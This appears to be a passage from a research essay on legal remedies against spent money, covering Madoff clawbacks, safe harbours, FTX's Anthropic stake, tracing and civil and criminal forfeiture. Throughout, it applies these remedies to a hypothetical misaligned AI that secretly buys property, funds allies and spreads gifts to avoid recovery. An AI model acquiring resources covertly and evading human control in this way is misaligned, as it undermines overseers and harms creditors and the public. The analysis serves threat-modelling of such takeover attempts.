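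The safe harbour blocks claims of constructive fraud, preference claims, and claims that a trustee borrows from state law. A trustee who can prove that the debtor made a payment with actual intent to defraud can still sue under section 548, but only over payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy.

In 2014 the Second Circuit applied the safe harbour to Madoff's customers. Madoff had not bought the shares listed on their statements, but the customers had signed agreements for him to trade on their behalf, and the court held that these were securities contracts. Picard therefore could not use New York's six-year look-back period. Madoff's firm collapsed in December 2008, so a customer who had withdrawn fictitious profits in 2004 could now keep them, but Picard could still sue for those withdrawn in 2007.

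The Fairfield funds' suits show how much money the safe harbour can protect. Fairfield Sentry was probably the largest of the feeder funds, which collected investors' money and passed it to Madoff, according to Nelson Mullins' *Second Circuit Applies Safe Harbor to Shield Madoff-Related Transfers*. It and the related funds that failed with it were based in the British Virgin Islands. Their liquidators, who do much the same job as bankruptcy trustees, filed about 300 actions in the United States to recover roughly $6 billion that the funds had paid to investors who cashed in their shares before the collapse.

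The liquidators alleged that recipients knew, or had reason to know, that Madoff's fraud had inflated the value of those shares (Octus, *Second Circuit Shields $6B Madoff Redemptions from Clawback Under Bankruptcy Safe Harbor*). They asked for a constructive trust under British Virgin Islands law. In *In re Fairfield Sentry Ltd* (2025), the Second Circuit held that section 546(e) barred the claims. Batiste's *In re Fairfield Sentry Ltd* notes that the exception for intentional fraud did not help the liquidators, because it covers suits under section 548 and they were relying on foreign law.

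The liquidators also argued that an American safe harbour should not govern payments made abroad. The court disagreed, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Applies Bankruptcy Code's Securities Safe Harbor*, written by the defendants' lawyers. Section 561(d) of the Code extends the safe harbour to cases under chapter 15, which gives foreign liquidators access to American courts, and the judges read the section as clearly intended to cover foreign transactions. They also thought that the liquidators wanted the benefits of chapter 15 without its limits, according to KRyS Global's *Safe harbour blocks foreign common law claims in Ch15, Second Circuit affirms* (2025).

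The Second Circuit declined in October 2025 to revisit its decision (Law360, *In Re*, 2025), and the Supreme Court then refused to hear the funds' appeal (Law360, *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal*). An investor who ignored signs of fraud may therefore have to return money to Picard, who can use section 548, but not to Fairfield's liquidators.

An AI's company could benefit people in a similar way by buying shares from them. If it became insolvent after paying far too much for shares in a chip-maker, the overpayment would ordinarily be recoverable as constructive fraud, but the safe harbour in section 546(e) might protect the sellers. In *Merit Management v. FTI Consulting* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a payment does not fall within the safe harbour merely because it passed through a bank acting as an intermediary.

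### Banks that only pass money on

Most large payments go through several banks. If each bank counted as the initial transferee, a trustee could demand the full sum from any of them, and a bank that merely credits a customer's account gives the debtor nothing in return.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled out that result in *Bonded Financial Services v. European American Bank* (1988). Michael Ryan controlled Bonded, which sent the bank a $200,000 cheque with a note asking it to deposit the money in his account. Ten days later Ryan told the bank to use $200,000 from the account to pay down a loan. Bonded soon went bankrupt, and its trustee sued the bank.

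The court held that a transferee must have dominion over the money, meaning the right to use it for its own purposes. The bank had no such right while the money was in Ryan's account, so it was only a conduit and Ryan was the initial transferee. Once the bank took the loan repayment, it could use the money as it liked and became a subsequent transferee. But it had given value, because Ryan owed it $200,000 less, and the court found that it had acted in good faith.

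The conduit rule protects banks and payment processors that handle an AI's transfers without knowing what they are for. It is less likely to protect a human ally who receives the AI's money in a personal account and sends it on as instructed, and it did not protect the woman in the Whitlock case.

### Recipients who have already spent the money

English law gives more protection than American bankruptcy law to some honest recipients who no longer have the money. The main case is *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). A partner in a London solicitors' firm stole money from its client account and gambled with it at the Playboy Club. The firm sued the club, which had not suspected the theft.

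Like the innkeeper in Miller's case, the club argued that it had given value for the stolen money. The House of Lords disagreed, because gambling contracts were void at the time and the gaming chips were only a convenient way to place bets. But the Lords took into account the winnings the club had paid out, so it had to repay only about £150,000, roughly its overall gain from the gambler.

The defence of change of position protects honest recipients whose circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to make them repay in full. Spending the money is not enough by itself. Suppose someone receives £10,000 by mistake and uses it for rent. They would have had to pay the rent anyway, so they are still £10,000 better off. If they had instead honestly believed the money was theirs and given it to a charity they would not otherwise have supported, they would have a much better defence.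 The defence is not available to someone who spends the money after learning of the mistake.

Sections 548(c) and 550(b) of the US Bankruptcy Code let a recipient rely on having given value in good faith, but having spent the money is generally no defence. If an insolvent company gives $1 million to a medical charity, which spends it all on vaccines, a trustee can still claim $1 million from the charity because the charity, though it acted honestly, gave the company nothing in return.

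The contrast is partly due to the different kinds of claim. The solicitors sued because the club had unfairly gained from stolen money, and some American law on unjust gains is similar. Morris, Manning & Martin's *Case Summary* describes New York's rule on mistaken payments, which excuses recipients from repaying if they relied on the mistake and changed their position so much that repayment would be unjust. In English insolvency cases, judges also have some discretion over what order to make when they undo a transfer under section 423.

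Even in the United States, a right to recover $1 million may be worth little if the recipient has spent the money and has no other property. The trustee may prefer a small settlement to years of litigation.

### What the seller's protection leaves behind

These rules protect most of the people the AI's company paid in the $100 million example. The table covers the case where the company went bankrupt within the look-back period, was insolvent when it spent the money, and paid fair prices to sellers who suspected nothing.

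| Recipient | Amount | What a trustee could probably claim from the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Previous owner of the warehouse and servers | $40 million | Nothing |
| Manufacturer of the cooling equipment | $25 million | Nothing once it has delivered; before that, the equipment or a refund |
| The ally's relatives and a political campaign | $15 million | All of it, if they still have the means to pay |
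| Computing firm and engineers | $20 million | Probably nothing |

About $85 million of the $100 million is therefore largely safe from clawback once the manufacturer has delivered. For most of these payments, the critic is right that a court can't easily recover money already spent.

However, only the sellers can use this defence. The company still owns the warehouse, which a trustee can sell for the creditors. The company could not defeat the creditors' claim by showing that it paid a fair price, since that payment is why it owns the building.

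Sellers also have a reason to take warning signs seriously. The warehouse's owner might know that the buyer has no employees, that its money comes from several unrelated companies, and that nobody from the buyer will meet in person. If a court later finds that the buyer bought the warehouse to cheat its creditors, the owner might have to show that investigating would not have uncovered the fraud. An owner who failed to show this could lose the $40 million without automatically getting the warehouse back.

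That threat would deter few sellers while nobody suspected the company, because inquiry notice starts from what the seller knows. It would be much stronger if a government publicly named the company as a front for an AI. Sellers who had seen the warning would risk losing whatever the company paid them, and many would presumably refuse to deal with it. The warning would not undo the company's earlier purchases, though. If the company was solvent and its creditors had no reason to sue, the state would need another legal ground for taking the warehouse, such as a connection between the building and a crime.

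## What the Madoff trustee recovered, and how typical it is

Irving Picard, the trustee for Bernard Madoff's failed investment firm, had recovered about $15.4 billion by March 2026. That equals about three-quarters of the value of the customer claims he has accepted, and nearly all of it came from people and institutions the firm had paid. Clawback can therefore recover a great deal of money that a fraudster has already paid out. But few trustees have Picard's advantages. His biggest targets were rich and easy to find, the firm had kept good records of its payments, and the brokerage industry covered his costs.

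### Cash in, cash out

Picard first had to work out who had lost money. Madoff sent his customers statements showing profits on shares that the firm had never bought. Some customers wanted Picard to pay them according to their last statements, dated 30 November 2008. He instead subtracted the cash each customer had taken out from the cash they had put in, which he calls the net investment method. Customers who had put in more than they took out are net losers and can claim the difference. Those who had taken out more are net winners. They have no claim, and Picard can sue them for some of their profit.

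Suppose Anna deposited $1 million in 1995 and withdrew $1.6 million before the firm collapsed in December 2008. Ben deposited $1 million in 2005 and withdrew $200,000.

| | Anna (net winner) | Ben (net loser) |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Withdrawals | $1,600,000 | $200,000 |
| Balance on last statement | $900,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Claim under the net investment method | None | $800,000 |

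If Picard had $700,000 and divided it according to Anna's and Ben's account statements, Anna would get $300,000 and Ben $400,000. Anna had already withdrawn $600,000 more than she deposited, while Ben had not yet recovered his deposit, so every dollar she received would come at his expense. Under the net investment method, Ben would get the whole $700,000.

Picard can also sue Anna, even if she suspected nothing, because she gave the firm nothing in return for its invented profits. Say she withdrew $250,000 in the last two years, after she had already recovered her deposit. All of that was profit, so Picard can demand it. The securities safe harbour protects the other $350,000, which she withdrew earlier.

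The Second Circuit upheld the method in August 2011, as Picard recounts. Madoff had made up the balances, so paying customers according to their statements would have let him decide how much each of them got. The judges refused to treat "fictitious and arbitrarily assigned paper profits as real". The Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeals.

The method is hard on people who invested early. Some had paid income tax on profits that never existed and wanted credit for it. Others asked for an adjustment for inflation or interest, which the Second Circuit refused in 2015. So a customer who deposited $100,000 in 1985 and withdrew $100,000 in 2008 counts as having lost nothing, although prices had roughly doubled in between. But adjusting that customer's claim would have left less for people like Ben, and it is hard to see a fairer rule while some customers have not recovered their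 original deposits.

Customers had also moved balances between Madoff accounts. If Anna had transferred $300,000 of invented profit to her son's account, he might have claimed it as his own deposit. Picard gave no credit for profits transferred this way, and three courts upheld his approach between 2014 and 2017.

### Where the $15.4 billion came from

The accounts attached to Picard's April 2026 report list every kind of receipt since the firm collapsed. Grouped together, they look like this:

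| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements of lawsuits | $12,159 million | 79.1% |
| Settlements before a lawsuit | $1,904 million | 12.4% |
| Other recoveries from customers | $112 million | 0.7% |
| Cash and securities from the firm's own accounts | $866 million | 5.6% |
| Earnings on the money while Picard held it | $232 million | 1.5% |
| Closing out trades with brokers and clearing houses | $78 million | 0.5% |
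| Sales of the firm's property | $18 million | 0.1% |
| Everything else | $10 million | 0.1% |

The first three rows add up to about $14.2 billion, or 92% of the total. Without that money, Picard would have had little to distribute. The firm's accounts, unfinished trades and property brought in about $960 million, less than five cents for each dollar of accepted claims. The property included an air charter business, which raised $6.5 million, and sports tickets, which raised $91,037.

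The cash came from customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited, and from banks, investment funds and the tax authorities. Fortune (2018) attributed most of it to lawsuits against those customers, which is a fair description of the largest settlement. Madoff Trustee (2026), the website on which Picard publishes his results, lists the main agreements. JPMorgan Chase paid $325 million to settle clawback claims, and another $218 million went to settle other claims by Picard and a class action. The Internal Revenue Service returned $326 million because Madoff's firm had sent it tax on foreign customers' dividends that never existed.

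Much of the rest came from feeder funds. The Tremont group paid $1.025 billion, the Kingate funds $860 million and Thema International about $687 million. Some feeder funds were net losers. The Maxam fund, for example, had a claim of about $215 million for money it never got back, but still returned the $97.8 million that it and related defendants had withdrawn. Being a net loser doesn't protect a recipient who withdrew money shortly before the collapse or who ignored signs of fraud.

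A settlement can also help customers without bringing in much cash. Picard sued the Fairfield and Greenwich funds and others for about $3.5 billion. The Fairfield funds' liquidators agreed to pay $70 million and to reduce the funds' own claims by $730 million, which left more for the other claimants.

Picard recovered only $809,850 from suppliers that the firm had paid shortly before its collapse, and $10,675 from employees. Recipients of donations paid back $875,000, and refunds of political contributions came to $144,500. Investors, by comparison, returned billions. The warehouse's seller and the engineers in the $100 million example are more like Madoff's suppliers than his investors, because they gave something of real value in return for the money.

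By 21 August 2026 the total had reached $15.485 billion, including agreements that the other side had yet to pay, according to Madoff Trustee.

### Picower, Katz and Wilpon, and the Sages

Almost a third of Picard's recoveries came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, an investor. Court papers named him as the biggest single beneficiary of the fraud, according to Sherwood News. His estate gave up about $7.2 billion, of which $5 billion went to Picard and $2.2 billion to the Justice Department.

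A bankruptcy judge approved Picard's share in January 2011, but appeals delayed the money until July 2012, three and a half years after the firm collapsed. In September 2012 Picard made his largest distribution, which raised the portion of each accepted claim he had paid from 4.6% to 38.2%. If Picower's estate had been empty, Picard's total recoveries by March 2026 would have been about 51% of accepted claims instead of 76%.

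Saul Katz and Fred Wilpon, business partners who owned the New York Mets baseball team, took longer to pay a much smaller sum. They and their associates had both net-winning and net-losing accounts. In 2012 they agreed to repay $162 million, covering six years of fictitious profits, and gave Picard their claims of about $177 million on the losing accounts. Whenever he distributed money to customers, he kept the share due on those accounts and subtracted it from their debt.

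In 2016 Katz and Wilpon asked for more time to pay their $162 million settlement and agreed to pay interest. They finished paying in June 2021. About $123 million came from payouts on their own claims and about $41 million from cash instalments, which is slightly more than $162 million in total, presumably because of the interest. The other customers benefited from the full amount, since Katz and Wilpon would otherwise have collected the $123 million themselves. But Picard already had that money, so only about a quarter of the settlement was new cash.

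The Sage family litigated for much longer. After a trial in early 2022, a federal judge ordered two businesses, Sage Associates and Sage Realty, and three members of the family to pay Picard a total of $16.88 million. Malcolm Sage appealed. The Second Circuit ruled for Picard in August 2023, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2024.

In April 2023 Picard started three more suits against members of the family, as subsequent transferees, to recover money the businesses had passed on to them. He dropped one in 2024 and settled another in 2025. The third, against Malcolm Sage and Lynne Florio, was still going in April 2026. Their lawyers had withdrawn in August 2024. The court gave them nine months to find new ones, but they found none and represented themselves. They then asked the district court to set aside the 2022 judgment, lost, and appealed again. Four years after winning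 at trial, Picard was still disputing which documents they had to produce.

A recipient who wants to keep the money can therefore cause years of delay even without a good defence. Picower's estate had far more to lose and settled much sooner, so the size of a claim does not reliably predict how long recovery will take.

### Seventeen years and $2.8 billion in costs

By March 2026 the recovery had cost $2.81 billion to administer, or about 18 cents for each dollar Picard recovered. His law firm, BakerHostetler, received $1.83 billion of this in fees. Consultants received $524 million, and $92 million went to hosting, presumably of electronic documents.

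The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit that Congress created in 1970 and the brokerage industry finances, paid all of Picard's costs, so none came out of the customers' money. SIPC also advanced customers up to $500,000 each on their claims, about $850 million in total. According to Fortune, Picard has said the effort would have stalled years earlier without SIPC. If he had taken his costs out of the recoveries, the remainder would have covered about 62% of accepted claims instead of 76%.

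SIPC's advances mattered most to smaller investors. Ben, with his $800,000 claim, could have received $500,000 from SIPC and the rest from Picard's first two distributions, so he might have had all his money back by September 2012. A customer with a $10 million claim would still be waiting for about $2.2 million today. SIPC (2026) reported that 1,547 of the 2,291 accounts with accepted claims would be fully repaid after the February 2026 distribution.

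Suppliers, employees, tax authorities and others have filed claims totaling about $1.7 billion. These rank behind customers' claims, and Picard has no money to pay them.

Most of the repayment came fairly early. Picard had distributed 57% of each accepted claim by the end of 2015, not counting SIPC's advances, and he added only about 16 percentage points in the next ten years. He had to hold back about $1.4 billion of the money until 2015 in case customers won compensation for inflation in court.

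Arguments about the law caused further delays. In 2014 a district judge held that section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets trustees pursue later recipients, does not apply to transfers made abroad. In 2016 the bankruptcy court followed that ruling and dismissed about 70 of Picard's suits and parts of about 20 others. The Second Circuit reversed those decisions in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. The separate dispute over what counts as good faith lasted until 2021.

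Picard still had 50 suits against subsequent transferees open in March 2026. Judging by their case numbers, 46 date from 2010 to 2012. The defendants include Citibank, Credit Suisse, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the National Bank of Kuwait. These defendants were easy to identify and presumably able to pay, but they could also afford a long defense. Picard was also still waiting for a ruling in a case he brought in Israel in 2015, which went to trial in 2024.

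These old suits can still be worth pursuing. In the six months to March 2026, Picard settled 13 cases and collected about $535 million from settlements. Judging by the Madoff case, a trustee may get a large sum within four years if one very rich recipient agrees to settle, but collecting from everyone can take decades.

### The Justice Department's separate fund

The US government also ran a compensation fund, the Madoff Victim Fund, whose payments are not part of Picard's $15.4 billion. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversaw it. According to Insurance Journal, the fund's tenth and last distribution brought its payments to $4.3 billion for 40,930 victims, who would recoup an average of 93.71% of their proven losses.

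The money came mainly from the Picower estate and a Justice Department settlement with JPMorgan. The government obtained it through forfeiture, and the Justice Department then chose to use it to compensate victims.

Picard accepts claims only from people who had an account with Madoff's firm, and the courts agreed with him that those who had invested through a feeder fund were not customers. Breeden's fund compensated these indirect investors directly, which helps explain why it had about 41,000 recipients while Picard has accepted claims on fewer than 2,300 accounts.

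Together the two efforts had recovered almost $20 billion by August 2026. Insurance Journal estimates the fraud at up to $64.8 billion, which includes the profits Madoff invented. Picard's recoveries equal only about 24% of that estimate. Recovery rates from different frauds are therefore hard to compare unless they all leave out fictitious profits.

### Stanford and FTX

Allen Stanford's fraud collapsed two months after Madoff's. Its receiver had clawed back $2.8 billion by October 2026, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Ponders Stanford Scheme Receiver's $30M Fee Bid*. In more than seventeen years, the receiver has recovered less than a fifth of what Picard did. The $2.8 billion is less than 40% of the more than $7 billion that Stanford's bank took in, but it must be a larger share of investors' losses, because the bank repaid some investors before it failed.

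By early 2026, the receiver for the Traders Domain had recovered much less, about 1% of customers' deposits. But he had been at work for only about fifteen months, and Picard had not yet made his first distribution at a similar stage. The receiver's suits over the scheme's payouts may still bring in more.

FTX's creditors did better than Madoff's customers, largely without recovering money from recipients. According to ABI, the exchange invested $500 million in the AI developer Anthropic in 2021 and held about 7.8% of the company. Fortune (2023) called the investment a jackpot that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had stumbled on while squandering his customers' money.

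The people running the bankruptcy sold the stake in two parts. The largest buyer, a company linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, agreed to pay almost $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. In *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*, Patrick reports that the remaining 15 million shares sold for $30 each, or just over $452 million. Creditors therefore got about $1.34 billion for an investment that had cost $500 million.

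FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution of about $900 million for 31 July 2026. According to Unchained, that payment would bring the total received to 105% of accepted claims for FTX's customers, 103% for general unsecured creditors, and 120% for people with the smallest claims. These percentages are in dollars, and customers' claims were based on what their cryptocurrency was worth when the exchange failed, so someone who had held bitcoin did not benefit from its later rise in price. The Anthropic shares were only one of the assets that funded the distributions.

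FTX contrasts with Madoff on the objection about spent money. Bankman-Fried's company had spent the $500 million long before anyone stopped it, and the spending left creditors better off than if the cash had stayed in the bank. No court had to reverse the purchase. The same is true of the warehouse full of servers, although used computers normally lose value, so creditors would probably get back less than the company paid.

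However, Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested, because it was the buyers of the shares who paid FTX's estate. If a misaligned AI bought shares to fund a business it wanted to succeed, creditors could recover the full price by selling the shares, and the business would still have the money.

FTX's estate has had less success with its clawback suit against Binance, which was still unresolved in 2026. The high payout to creditors mostly shows what a failed company may still own, and is weak evidence of how easily trustees can collect from the people it paid.

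### The adviser who owes $364 million

Victims may also have a claim against the wrongdoer personally. Bankman-Fried, for example, must forfeit $11.02 billion under a court order separate from the payouts to creditors, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has asked the Supreme Court to review his case, arguing, among other things, that the Constitution limits a fine that could leave him unable to support himself after prison.

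A restitution order, which requires an offender to compensate the victims of a crime, can produce very little money. InvestmentNews' *Defrauded funds fail to seize convicted advisor's $5.1M in accounts* (2026) describes a New York investment adviser who helped run what a court called a "Ponzi-like scheme". In 2023 a judge sentenced him to 13 months in prison and ordered him and a co-defendant to pay $364 million in restitution. After his release he paid $100 a month.

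The adviser's retirement account, life insurance and shares had grown from about $3.5 million at his sentencing to about $5.1 million. But the judge had not made the whole debt due at once. The adviser had to pay $40,000 before going to prison and then 10% of his monthly income, which he did. Four of his victims, with the government's support, asked for everything in the accounts. The trial court ordered him to hand over only the growth of about $1.5 million, and in September 2026 the Second Circuit refused to make him hand over the rest. Under the federal restitution statute, the government cannot collect faster than a fixed payment schedule allows while the offender keeps to it.

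The trial court has since raised his payments to $600 a month. He has also agreed to pay $600,000 over six years to settle a forfeiture claim, and 40% of the proceeds from selling two properties will go towards restitution.

A better sentencing order would have helped the victims only a little, because even the full $5.1 million is about 1.4% of what he owes. By the time a court convicts a fraudster, most of the money has usually gone to other people. Victims can get a substantial share back only by finding those people or whatever the money bought.

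### Why Madoff's money was easier to recover

Madoff Trustee describes Picard's recovery as far larger than any earlier one from a Ponzi scheme, both in dollars and as a percentage of the stolen money. Picard has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. If it is true, his results are close to the best anyone should expect. Several features of the case made those results possible.

The money had gone to a small number of very rich recipients. The Picower estate, the Tremont group, the Kingate funds, Thema International, and the family and associates of the investor Carl Shapiro together paid about $8.1 billion, more than half of what Picard recovered. Suing five defendants for billions is much cheaper than suing a hundred thousand for the same amount, and these five could pay.

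Picard also had unusually complete evidence. Madoff had invented the share trades, but his firm seems to have recorded the cash fairly accurately. Without those records, Picard could not have calculated what each customer had put in and taken out over several decades. Several hundred accounts showed withdrawals marked "PW", for profit withdrawal, and some customers disputed that they had received the money. One of them, Aaron Blecker, took the matter to trial in 2018. The bankruptcy judge accepted the firm's books as evidence and held that a PW entry meant the customer had received the cash unless the customer could show otherwise. Blecker, who had accepted statements with these entries for 23 years, could not, and he lost his appeals.

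The law also helped the trustee. Under the Ponzi presumption, he did not have to prove Madoff's intent for each payment. Net winners had few defences other than that a payment was too old to recover.

Finally, SIPC paid the Madoff trustee whether he won or lost. SIPC exists to protect the customers of failed brokerage firms, so a trustee for another kind of company would normally have to pay for lawsuits out of the money he had already collected. That makes it risky to spend ten years suing a foreign bank.

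A trustee might have few of these advantages with an AI's company. Suppose that, in the $100 million example, the $15 million in gifts had gone to three wealthy relatives by bank transfer. The trustee's position would be much like Picard's with Picower's estate, on a smaller scale, and the trustee could expect to recover most of the money within a few years. If the AI had instead sent $1,500 each to ten thousand people in forty countries, the trustee would spend more on finding and suing them than they could repay. The AI could also delete its own records, although the banks would still have theirs.

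If the AI spreads the money this thinly, each gift of $1,500 buys little loyalty, and any of the ten thousand recipients might wonder who sent it and tell someone. The people most useful to an AI would probably be those with money, property and standing, who are also the easiest for a trustee to find and sue.

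## Forfeiting what the money bought

A government can take a building or a yacht that someone bought with the proceeds of a crime, often without convicting anybody. The seller usually keeps the payment. Forfeiture therefore shows more directly than clawback that spent money can still be reached, because it takes what the money bought from the buyer. But the government must first link the property to a crime. If the criminal has exchanged the original proceeds for something else, the government must trace them, which means showing that one asset took the place of another.

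### Stolen premiums and a £1 million payout

The leading English case on tracing is the House of Lords' *Foskett v McKeown* (2000). In 1986 Timothy Murphy took out a £1 million life insurance policy with a premium of £10,220 a year. He paid the first two premiums with his own money, and the parties disputed the source of the third. For the fourth and fifth he used £20,440 belonging to about 220 people who had paid some £2.6 million for plots of land in the Algarve. Their money was supposed to stay in a separate account until they received their plots, but nobody developed the land and the money disappeared. Murphy died in 1991, and the insurer paid out £1,000,580, nine-tenths of it meant for his three children.

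The children said that the buyers should get nothing, or at most the £20,440 plus interest. Under the policy, the insurer would have paid the same £1 million even if Murphy had never paid the last two premiums. The Court of Appeal allowed the buyers only a refund with interest. The House of Lords disagreed by three votes to two and gave them a share of the payout. Their money had paid two of the five premiums, so their share was 40%, or about £400,000, almost twenty times what Murphy had taken from them for the premiums.

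The majority treated the case as one about ownership. The buyers had owned the money, so they owned a proportionate share of whatever it bought, and they did not need to show that their money had increased the payout. Lord Millett thought that it must be possible to say at any moment who owns a policy, without waiting to see which premiums mattered. *Foskett v McKeown*, a 2001 case note in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, explains that the two dissenting judges compared Murphy to a trustee who spends trust money on improving his own house. The trust can get its money back, but it gets a share of the house only if the work made the house more valuable.

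The decision was close, and Lord Browne-Wilkinson had meant to side with the children until he read Millett's draft. But the majority's rule is easier to defend for an ordinary purchase, where the stolen money plainly paid for part of the asset. If victims could recover only the sum taken, a thief who invested well could keep the gains or leave them to his family. Maitland Chambers' *FHR European Ventures LLP v Mankarious & Cedar Capital* (2016) summarises a case in which an English court followed *Foskett*. A secret commission had paid the first premium on several life policies, and the court gave the claimants a matching share of each policy.

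### When clean and dirty money mix

Stolen money can still be recovered after it is mixed with legitimate money. The legal scholar Whayman gives the example of a vase bought with £50 of the buyer's own money and £50 of someone else's. The other person can claim a proportionate interest in the vase.

Victims can choose either a share of the asset or a charge on it that secures repayment of the sum they lost. Suppose an AI steals $10 million, adds $30 million it earned honestly, and has an ally's company buy a warehouse for $40 million. The victim's money paid for a quarter of the building.

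| Later value of the warehouse | Quarter share | Charge for the sum stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The victim can take the share if the warehouse rises in value and the charge if it falls. Under *Foskett*, the victim has this choice against the wrongdoer and anyone who received the asset from the wrongdoer without paying for it, but not against other innocent people whose money went into the same asset. If the AI had stolen the other $30 million from a pension fund, and the warehouse were now worth $20 million, the victim would get $5 million and the fund $15 million.

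Bank accounts are harder, because money from different sources mixes in them. A rule from *Clayton's Case* (1816) treats the first money paid into a current account as the first to leave it. Suppose an AI pays in $10 million stolen from Anna on Monday and $10 million stolen from Ben on Tuesday, then spends $10 million on computer chips and loses the rest. Under this rule, Anna could claim all the chips and Ben would get nothing. Courts can ignore the rule where it would be unjust, and would probably let Anna and Ben share the chips equally.

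Tracing fails when no remaining asset can be treated as a substitute for the money. In the $100 million example, it would work well for the warehouse but poorly for the $20 million spent on wages and rented computing. A victim would have to persuade a court that the trained model is a substitute for that $20 million.

### Criminal forfeiture

Victims use tracing to claim what is theirs, whereas forfeiture gives the property to the state. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2023) distinguishes two procedures in US federal law. Criminal forfeiture is part of a prosecution and depends on convicting the owner:

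1. Prosecutors list the property in the indictment.
2. They can ask the court to stop the owner selling or moving it before trial. They can even do this before the indictment if they show a "substantial probability" of winning the property and a risk that it will otherwise disappear. Such an early order lasts up to 90 days unless the court extends it.
3. If the court convicts the owner, the judge decides whether the property has the necessary link to the crime. Either side can ask for a jury to decide this if a jury heard the trial.
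4. The court makes a preliminary order, and the government notifies anyone else who may have an interest in the property.
5. Those people can ask for a hearing. They must show that they had a better right to the property when the crime took place, or that they later bought it in good faith.

The rules come from a drug statute, the U.S. Code's *Criminal forfeitures* section, but they also apply to other federal crimes. In drug cases, the court also presumes that property is forfeitable if the trafficker acquired it around the time of the offence and had no other likely source for it.

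In a criminal forfeiture, a court can take only the convicted person's interest in the property. An AI cannot be a criminal defendant under current law, so prosecutors would have to convict the human ally or the company. If the ally believed they were working for an ordinary investor, there might be nobody to convict.

### Suing the warehouse

Civil forfeiture avoids that problem. It is an in rem action, a lawsuit against the property itself, and the government need not know who the owner is. It requires no criminal charge against the owner, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Forfeiture Overview*.

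Officers normally seize the property first. They can take a car or a boat without warning, but the owner of land or a building is ordinarily entitled to a hearing beforehand. In the simplest cases, their agency then has 60 days to notify people with an interest in the property, who can file a claim. If someone does, the government has 90 days to go to court or return the property. A judge can extend both deadlines. If nobody files a valid claim, the agency can declare the property forfeited without a trial. It can do this with cash, some vehicles and other property worth less than $500,000, but not with real estate.

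In court, the government must prove on the balance of probabilities that the property is forfeitable. If it claims that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must show a "substantial connection" between the property and the crime. Both requirements are in section 983 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title. Most of that section dates from a 2000 reform that made civil forfeiture less harsh on owners.

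The procedure suits a case in which the real owner can't appear in court. A claimant must describe their interest under penalty of perjury. Under the statute, a nominee who "exercises no dominion or control" over the property is not an owner. An ally who had only lent the AI their name would therefore have to lie under oath or lose the warehouse. The headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario, which officially belongs to humans, would be vulnerable in the same way.

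The government still has to prove a crime, which could be impossible if the AI had earned its money honestly. It may also need foreign help, because American courts can hear forfeiture cases about property abroad, but someone there has to hand it over. Money is easier to reach. If a foreign bank holds forfeitable funds and has an account with an American bank, US authorities can take the money from that account instead.

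### Buyers, sellers and people who receive gifts

Once a court orders forfeiture, the law treats the state as having owned the property since the crime. This is true of criminal forfeiture and, as PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* notes, of civil forfeiture too. A fraudster therefore cannot defeat the state's claim by giving the proceeds to a brother before the police arrive.

On its own, that rule would also harm honest buyers, so the law protects anyone who bought the property for value and had no reasonable cause to believe that it was forfeitable. If the ally's company sold its warehouse at a fair price to a furniture business that suspected nothing, the business could keep it, and the government would have to look for the money from the sale instead. Civil forfeiture law gives the same protection to people who sell goods or services for value, so whoever sold the warehouse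 to the ally's company could keep the $40 million while the government took the building.

People who receive gifts have less protection from forfeiture than they used to. In *United States v. 92 Buena Vista Avenue* (1993), a woman's house had been bought with drug money given to her, but she said she had not known where the money came from. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she could defend her ownership on that ground even though she had paid nothing. Congress largely ended this defence for gifts in 2000, and someone who acquires property after the crime must now normally have given value for it. An exception for some family homes does not cover those bought with criminal proceeds, so the woman's defence would fail today.

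A person who already owned the property when the crime took place has a different defence. They must show that they did not know about the crime, or that once they found out they did everything reasonable to stop it, such as telling the police and withdrawing permission to use the property. If the AI's company had rented its warehouse and used it for fraud, a landlord who discovered this and kept collecting rent would risk losing the building. Forfeiture gives people who deal with an AI a reason to stop cooperating as soon as they learn what it is doing.

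### When the original property is gone

If a convicted criminal has hidden the proceeds, sent them abroad or given them to someone who can keep them, the court can order the forfeiture of substitute assets, which are other property of the defendant's, up to the same value. Suppose a court convicts the ally of a fraud that brought them $5 million, and the ally has sent the money to an account nobody can find. The government could take a $1 million house the ally inherited years before the fraud. The court can also order the ally to pay what is missing, which lets the government collect from future earnings.

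Substitution normally requires a conviction, so it is not available in a lawsuit against the property alone. Before trial, courts also can't freeze untainted assets that a defendant needs to pay a lawyer.

Congress decided that someone who passes on laundered funds without keeping them does not have to replace them from their own property, unless they carried out at least three transactions totalling $100,000 or more within twelve months. An ally who moved $40 million for an AI in several instalments would lose that protection.

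*Honeycutt v. United States* (2017) set a broader limit. Terry Honeycutt worked at his brother's hardware store in Tennessee, which sold large amounts of an iodine product that people used to make methamphetamine. His brother pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $200,000 of the store's profits. Prosecutors wanted Terry to forfeit the remaining $69,751, although he had no stake in the business. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, holding that a defendant must forfeit only what he personally obtained.

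WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Substantially Reduces Government's Ability to Seek Criminal Forfeitures* (2017) noted that the same procedures apply to fraud, corruption and sanctions cases, and predicted that the decision would have wide effects. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how far it extends beyond drug crimes. Where it applies, it limits what the state can take from an AI's helpers. If an AI stole $40 million and paid a helper $100,000, the helper might have to forfeit only the $100,000. The government would have to find the rest, or whatever the AI had bought with it.

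### What 1MDB's money bought

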